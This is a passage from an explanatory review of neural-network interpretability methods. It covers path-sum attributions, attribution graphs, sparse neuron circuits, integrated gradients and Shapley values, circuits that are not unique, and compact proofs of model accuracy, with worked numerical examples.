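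They first compared four classes of image, using blocks 1 and 5. In every class, most of the output came from paths that bypassed the heads in both blocks and paths that used a head only in block 5. Paths through a head in each block had a small net contribution because their positive and negative contributions were similar in size.

These results depended on the choice of blocks. With blocks 1 and 10, paths that bypassed both sets of heads carried nearly all of the output. With blocks 5 and 10, the largest share came from paths that used a head in block 5 and bypassed the heads in block 10.

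The "bypassing" paths form a broad category because they can still use the heads in all the other blocks. The results therefore show roughly where the computation happens but little about what it does. Certain combinations of heads tended to act together, and their effects changed size and sometimes sign between images of the same class. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know what these combinations mean.

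### Freezing the nonlinear steps

The other common approach is to keep fine-grained units and freeze everything nonlinear. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) did this in GPT-2 small by inserting modules in which few units are active at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed a related method for larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

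Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLP layers, with up to 30 million units called features. At most a few hundred are active for each token, and many of the features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a place or the first letter of a word. For each text, they freeze the attention patterns and the steps that rescale the residual stream. They also add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's.

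The corrected model reproduces the original output exactly for that text, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph. Its nodes are features, input tokens, corrections and outputs, and each edge sums all the linear routes between two nodes through attention heads and skip connections.

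A single matrix calculation then sums every path in the graph. If A holds the strength of each edge, A² holds the sums over all two-step paths, A³ the sums over all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

```
B = A + A² + A³ + …  =  (I − A)⁻¹ − I
```

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because the graph has no loops. If A holds the small network's weights, with all three gates at 1, then B gives −2 for the paths from x1 to y and 0 for those from x2. These are the coefficients in 5 − 2x1.

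Before applying the formula, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge with its absolute value or set the negative ones to zero, then rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If we use absolute values and leave out the biases in the small network at (1, 4), x2 supplies four-fifths of the input to both h1 and h2, so its influence on the output is 0.8 even though its two path terms cancel. The calculation identifies the nodes with strong connections to the output but cannot show whether their effects cancel.

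This is enough for its main purpose, deciding which nodes to remove. Pruning typically removes nine out of ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making such graphs from openly available models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

Much of the exactness comes from the corrections. Without them and without freezing, the largest substitute for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test texts, with easy cases excluded. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from input tokens, and the rest came from corrections, which the graph does not explain.

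Ameisen and colleagues' method freezes attention, so it also cannot show how a word affects where the model directs its attention. One text began "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model correctly completed the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" had little influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affected where the model directed its attention.

### Individual neurons in a language model

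Features require a lot of extra training, and their corrections are hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead used the original MLP units, usually called neurons, in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters.

The method freezes the attention patterns, the rescaling steps and the nonlinear part of each neuron, then calculates every neuron's contribution in one backward pass. Where the model multiplies two computed values, the method halves the slope for each. Otherwise each value would get credit for the whole product, which would then be counted twice.

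The method was tested on subject-verb agreement, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". Keeping about 200 of the top-ranked neurons and setting the rest to their average values was enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons for each token. Integrated gradients with ten steps took ten times as many backward passes as this method and generally chose worse neurons.

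Connections were less sparse than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the preference.

They also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the method found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups, all except "state", changed the model's answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

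This circuit has few neurons but may have many paths, because skip connections allow a neuron to affect any later layer. If the 257 neurons were spread evenly over the model's 32 layers, each layer would have about eight, and a path could pass through one or none of them. That gives 9^32, or about 3 × 10^30, possible paths, more than in the twelve-layer digit network. Arora and colleagues don't list these paths, and they say that even the neurons in a reasonably full circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily.

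### Reading the weights directly

All of these methods explain a network's behavior on particular inputs. A description of the weights alone would apply to every input, but a path's weights can be large even if the path never matters in practice. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) studies this problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters.

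Multiplying the model's matrices together gave a separate weight for each direct link between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which increased the number of weights to about 331 million. Some of the largest were useless or harmful. After the token "IN", the strongest direct link was to "utions", a continuation that never occurred in the training data. Other paths usually outweighed this link, so it did little damage.

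Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's error by only 0.01, from about 3.3. But roughly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Writing out the links separately made the description of this model longer even after heavy pruning, since keeping only 2% of the expanded weights would still leave about twice as many numbers as the original model had.

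A better choice of parts might shorten it. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simpler matrices, each of which responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern. Many of the parts in attention layers span several heads, so analysing one head at a time would split them.

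Braun and colleagues' method used about 10,000 parts and marked an average of 205 as important for each token. Together, the parts performed almost as well as the original model, with an error of 2.72 compared with 2.71. When only the parts marked as important for each token were kept, the error rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training.

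## What exactness does and does not establish

The full sum over paths introduces no approximation error, because it only rearranges the network's own arithmetic. By contrast, when Braun and colleagues kept only the important parts of their model, its error rose. A user of LIME also has to check whether the fitted linear model approximates the network well enough, which is unnecessary with an exact sum because there is no separate model.

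The terms of an exact path sum also add up to the network's whole output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that attributions to the inputs alone cannot always add up to the raw output. For example, if a function always returns 5, no input affects it, so each input should get zero, and the zeros don't add up to 5. Integrated gradients and Shapley values avoid this problem by explaining the output's change from a baseline, while the path sum gives biases their own terms.

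Listing the paths also makes cancellation visible. The path list for (1, 4) shows x2's terms of +4 and −4 separately, while any account with one number per input has to combine them. The strong paths of Liu and colleagues' digit unit nearly cancel on images of a 3, so the unit would have looked unimportant from its total alone.

### Three exact values for one input

Exact methods can still give different results. The table compares their results for the small network at (1, 4) with the effect of resetting one input to 0 and leaving the other unchanged.

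| | x1 | x2 | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path sum with fixed gates | −2 | 0 | +5 | 3, the output |
| Integrated gradients | −1.2 | +3.2 | none | 2, the change from the baseline |
| Shapley values | −1 | +3 | none | 2, the change from the baseline |
| Output lost by resetting the input | −2 | +2 | none | 0 |

Resetting x2 lowers the output by 2, and none of the three methods gives x2 a value of 2. Lowering x2 gradually, with x1 at 1, shows where the drop occurs:

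| Range of x2 | Gates of h1, h2 | Slope for x2 | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 down to 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 down to 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 down to 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The path sum uses only the gates at (1, 4), so its zero is correct as x2 falls from 4 to 3 and wrong after that. Integrated gradients accounts for gate changes, but it moves x1 and x2 together. Along that line, the slope in x2 is 1 for four-fifths of x2's distance of 4, which gives 3.2. When x2 moves alone, the slope is 1 for only half the distance, which gives 2. The Shapley value is 3, the average of x2's effect when x1 is present (2) and when x1 is absent (4).

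With (1, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values would both attribute exactly 2 to x2. Sarpong and Commey point out that if only one input differs from the baseline and the output changes, completeness requires that input to have a nonzero attribution. Here x2 gets the whole change, because both methods give zero to an input that stays at its baseline value. Someone who wants to know what happens when x2 alone drops to zero should use that baseline or run the network on (1, 0).

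For x1, the path sum matches the effect of the reset. No gate changes as x1 falls from 1 to 0, except that h2 reaches zero at the end, so the formula 5 − 2x1 holds throughout. However, the effects of separate resets cannot replace the other methods, because they add up to 0 even though the output rose by 2 from the baseline.

### Same function, different paths

Path values have a further dependence, on how the network computes its function. Suppose someone adds two units to the small network's first layer. Both compute ReLU(x2), and they feed g with weights of +100 and −100. Their effects always cancel, so the network's output stays the same for every input, but the list of paths changes a great deal:

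| At (1, 4), with baseline (0, 0) | Original | With the two extra units |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients of x1 and x2 | −1.2 and 3.2 | −1.2 and 3.2 |
| Largest path term | 4 | 400 |
| Total size of all path terms | 17 | 817 |
| Path-norm | 11 | 211 |
| Cancellation ratio of integrated path contributions | 3 | 403 |
| Shapley value of x2 → h1 → g → y | 3.5 | 2.9 |

The two new paths have terms of +400 and −400 and come first in any ranking by strength. They also affect the Shapley values of the old paths. In contexts that include the −100 path but not the +100 path, g is off, so no path through h1 or h2 has any effect.

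Explanations can grow in a similar way. A causal model of a network consists of variables and rules for computing them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that adding a variable that does not contribute to the output gives a new, equally faithful causal model.

Merging identical units would remove the two extra paths, since the units' outgoing weights sum to zero. But redundancy is not always this easy to find. Stock and Gribonval's two equivalent networks have different path products, and neither contains a pair of identical units.

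The usual reply is that an explanation of how a network works should depend on its implementation. The ±400 terms describe something real about the enlarged network. If the weight of +100 were 1% too large, the output at (1, 4) would rise from 3 to 7. In the original network, a 1% error in any one weight or bias changes that output by at most 0.04. Deleting the +100 connection from the enlarged network would turn g off and lower the output to −1. Anyone who plans to prune that network or store its weights less precisely needs to know about the two ±400 paths.

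*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) gives another reason to study the implementation. Networks with similar training and performance can have very different weights, and knowing how a particular network works lets us simplify it with less loss.

The reply is convincing for questions about the network's internal workings. It doesn't help someone who asks how a loan decision depends on income, because two networks that make identical decisions could produce different lists. This difference also limits what a measure of cancellation can show. Liu and colleagues found that cancellation increased threefold from connections to paths, but that increase depends on the weights that training produced, and someone could make it several times larger without changing any prediction.

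### Predicting the effect of changes

If path contributions describe a mechanism, they should predict the effect of intervening on it. Liu and colleagues tested this with path patching, which feeds the baseline into chosen paths and the actual input into the rest of the network.

Their four-path example, d = a + b − ab, shows that patching results need careful interpretation. When a and b are both 1, the output is 1. Patching each path in turn while leaving the others intact gives effects that add up to 0, because the product's full effect is counted twice, once for each path through it. Restoring each path on its own gives effects that add up to 2, because the product stays at 0 unless both of its paths are restored. The path contributions add up to 1, which matches the output.

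In the digit network, Liu and colleagues compared the two measures for the unit whose paths cancel. Besides testing its strongest paths individually, they patched all its paths with positive contributions at once, then all those with negative contributions, and then all 16,384. They did this for each of the 100 combinations of a digit and a score, and the effect of patching was always close to the sum of the contributions.

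This is good evidence for that unit, though a more demanding test would change more of the network. One unit among 128 probably changes few later gates, and when no gate changes, patching and integration give the same result. They can differ when a single path controls a gate. In the small network, patching the path from x1 through h2 changes the output by 1, while the path's contribution is −0.2.

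Liu and colleagues argue that patching makes one large change, which may push a network outside its normal operating range, whereas integration adds up many small ones. But integration may also push the network outside that range, because the line from a black image to a handwritten digit passes through very faint digits, which may not have appeared in the training data.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found much weaker agreement in a language model, GPT-2 small. They used a sparse autoencoder, an added module that rewrites the model's internal state as a list of features, few of which are active at once. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other had a hidden layer of 32 ReLU units.

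Attribution methods then scored 116 features by their influence on each probe. To measure the features' actual effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased them one at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much more likely "wonderful" became, relative to "awful", as the next word. The table gives the correlations between scores and effects.

| Probe | Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
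| Linear | SHAP and integrated gradients (identical here) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Hidden layer | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Hidden layer | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Hidden layer | Slopes × distance from baseline | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the four correlations above 0.25 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the probe with a hidden layer, the attribution methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of causal faithfulness.

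The attributions can be correct despite the low correlations, because they explain the probes, while the effects come from GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately. SHAP is exact for the linear probe, so setting a feature to its background average would change that probe's score by exactly the feature's Shapley value. The experiment therefore shows that an exact explanation of one model can be a poor guide to another, even when the first model takes its inputs from the second.

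The near-zero correlation for direction probably also has a simpler cause. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed values over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, the result is the feature's weight times the difference between its averages in those sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is mostly chance, and its sign means little. Scores for individual sentences, which avoid this problem, predicted direction better, but the average correlations among active features were still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other.

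In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that the cause of the change was known. After they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP scored 0.79 at distinguishing changed features from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, SHAP scored 0.52, although GPT-2's preference shifted in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

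### Keeping the output but losing the reason

Another common test is whether a small part of a network can reproduce the whole network's output. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) shows that a set of units can pass this test even if most of them took no part in the original calculation. The paper calls such a set a pathway, so one pathway can contain many network paths.

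The problem arises because removing a unit can switch on others. In the small network at (4, 5), for example, h2 keeps g off, so removing h2 turns g on. Khakzar and colleagues designed a pruning procedure to exploit this. It scores each unit by the size of its output times its slope, removes the lowest-scoring unit that is on, and repeats. It never removes units that are off, so the surviving set fills up with units that the pruning turned on.

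They applied the procedure to the image network VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping a tenth of the units. About 69% of the units it kept had been off in the full network. The procedure was designed to fail, but distillation-guided routing, a published method with the same aim that learns a multiplier for each unit, also selected about 8% of such units when its multipliers started at 1. Its selection matched the originally active units less closely when the multipliers started at random values.

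Khakzar and colleagues also generated images that produced the strongest response from each pathway. For a photograph of figs, pathways selected by their units' contributions produced images of figs, while most pathways selected by pruning produced images that resembled noise. They recommend selecting units by contribution, calculated either by multiplying a unit's output by its gradient or by using a form of integrated gradients that scales the unit's own output. Both methods assign a contribution of zero to any unit that is off.

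A path sum with fixed gates has the same safeguard, since an inactive path contributes zero. Integrated path contributions lack this safeguard. At (4, 5), g is off and none of the input paths is active, but the path from x2 through h1 was active along the first three-quarters of the integration line, so its contribution is 5 × 1 × 0.75 = 3.75. That number is correct for the change from the baseline, but it would mislead someone looking for the paths in use at (4, 5).

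### Many circuits that all pass

Even with stricter tests, more than one explanation can succeed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to check very large numbers of candidate explanations. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

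They looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they tested every possible circuit (a subset of the units and connections) by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits with no errors. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

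In the second, they started from an algorithm for XOR and looked for units that could represent its intermediate steps. A match passed only if changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding units in the network. They tested just two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median number of perfect matches, each of which places an algorithm's steps in particular units, rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the counts, but the reduction levelled off after about four functions.

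So many circuits were valid partly because the task was easy. XOR has only four possible inputs, and a circuit passed if it got them right, even if its internal values differed from the full network's. Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which have three units each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. They could not search the larger first part, so the total for the whole network is unknown.

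A blog post about this research, *Paper Spotlight* (2025), gives an example that fits on one line. A network has three hidden units, which equal x1, x2 and "x1 AND x2", and its output is 1 if

```
h1 + h2 − 2·h3 > ½
```

One reader could group the sum as (h1 − h3) + (h2 − h3). The brackets compute "x1 but not x2" and "x2 but not x1", so the output unit is an OR gate. Another reader could group it as (h1 + h2 − h3) − h3. This bracket computes "x1 OR x2", and the output is 1 if that holds and "x1 AND x2" does not, so the output unit is an AND gate. Both descriptions are correct for every input.

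The weights and the input determine the complete list of path terms, so the list does not have this ambiguity. But both readers would get the same list, so they could not use it to decide which description is better. The ambiguity returns when someone chooses some of the paths or gives a group of them a meaning.

Studies of larger models give conflicting results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds several circuits for the same behaviour in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and reports that they carry out the same function despite having different structures. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also finds that different reasonable choices of analysis produce different circuits, but the circuits it compares are not functionally interchangeable. If circuits more often differ in function, the choice between them matters in practice.

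*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of certain groups of neurons in existing language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Switching neurons off by setting them to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

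Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. On a practical view, several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. If uniqueness does matter, choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because in their experiments more than one explanation remained after selecting for size.

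### Whether completeness is worth having

Researchers also disagree about completeness itself. Sceptics see no reason why the network's slopes near a black image should count towards an explanation of a photograph. They also doubt that any sensible rule can fully divide a result among interacting causes.

In the small network, path Shapley values and integrated path contributions divided h2's effect of −1 between its two paths in different proportions, and nothing in the network determines which division is right.

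Supporters reply that attributions need a fixed total to be meaningful as shares. Without one, a method could double every attribution and there would be no basis for objecting. Liu and colleagues argue more specifically that completeness puts units, connections and paths on one scale, which makes it possible to compare cancellation between them.

Several proofs show that completeness conflicts with other desirable properties. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that it conflicts with a local form of sensitivity. The small network illustrates a conflict of this kind at (5, 4), where h1 and g are both off and small changes to either input leave the output at −1. A method that describes local effects must give both inputs zero, but completeness requires their values to add up to −2, the change in output from the baseline.

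For local questions, the plain slope is more reliable than integrated gradients or SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, slopes can always distinguish a network that responds to an input from one that barely does. Their theorem about complete and linear methods, described earlier, rules out any such guarantee for the other two methods. Even for a very simple family of one-input functions, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differed from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

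Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They trained ten networks on each dataset. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. Slopes and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did better on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network on altered inputs and observing the output directly.

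This advice matters because people act on attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. But a value near zero can also be an average of large effects in opposite directions.

The theorem does not apply to the path sum with fixed gates. Dividing each input's total by its value gives the correct local slope, −2 for x1 and 0 for x2, and adding the bias terms to the totals gives the output. However, at (1, 4) the biases contribute +5 to an output of 3, and a user learns little about the inputs from that contribution.

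*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings instead of sums. It proves that if features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here describes the ranking and does not mean that values add up. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. This result does not affect the exactness of a list of paths, since the list describes one trained network. But if retraining would produce an equally accurate network with a different list, the first list is a poor basis for conclusions about the data.

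### Length against accuracy

An exact explanation can be unhelpful if it is as long as the calculation it explains. Gross and colleagues propose measuring this by turning an explanation into a proof that the network reaches some level of accuracy, then recording that level and how much computation the proof takes.

In one study, 151 small transformers were trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. Running a model on all 17 million possible sequences proves its exact accuracy, but doesn't require understanding how the model works.

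The shorter proofs start from a sum over paths, which splits the model into a direct route from the last number to the output, a part that sets how much attention each number gets, and a part that copies the numbers. Gross and colleagues found that raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the attention head mostly copies the largest number.

| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
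|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Use the three parts, and run only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the rest of the interpretation as well | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for combining bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and proves an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times fewer operations than the second, but the accuracy it proves is another 25 points lower. The models' actual accuracy is the same in every row. The proven accuracy falls because the proof has to assume the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out.

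The last row shows how much such assumptions can loosen a bound. Bounding two terms separately allows a number they share to take a different value in each, as with the interval bounds for the small network. The missing technique moves the shared number's average effect into one of the terms before bounding them.

Among proofs of the same length, those based on better explanations gave tighter bounds. Some proofs replace a table of attention scores with a simple approximation, and these proofs guaranteed higher accuracy for models where the approximation was closer. But small errors can build up. When Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices behind the table one at a time, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established nothing useful. Path-norm bounds are loose for a similar reason.

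*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which applies ideas from the philosophy of science to interpretability, describes compact proofs as rewarding accuracy and simplicity together. A full list of paths does badly by this standard because it is accurate but not simple. For the three-layer digit network, the list has about 12,000 times as many terms as a forward pass has multiplications, though both give the same output for one image.

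Proofs and interventions provide different kinds of evidence. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups. The researchers discovered gaps in their understanding of some models when they failed to prove accuracy bounds for them. For models they did understand, they proved tight bounds in much less time than checking every input would take. They also repeated an earlier study's interventions on a model that could not work the way that study proposed, and the results still seemed to support the study's explanation. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless bound as only weak evidence against one, since a partly correct explanation may not yield a useful bound.

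Gross and colleagues' models had no MLP layers, which contain most of the units that path methods list. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to an MLP in a network that performs modular addition. It interprets the layer as estimating an integral by summing the areas of rectangles whose widths and heights come from the weights. The aim is to bound the layer's behaviour in time proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, whereas running it on every input takes time proportional to their product.

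In all this work, people wrote the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. It proposes deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can be trained automatically on the model.
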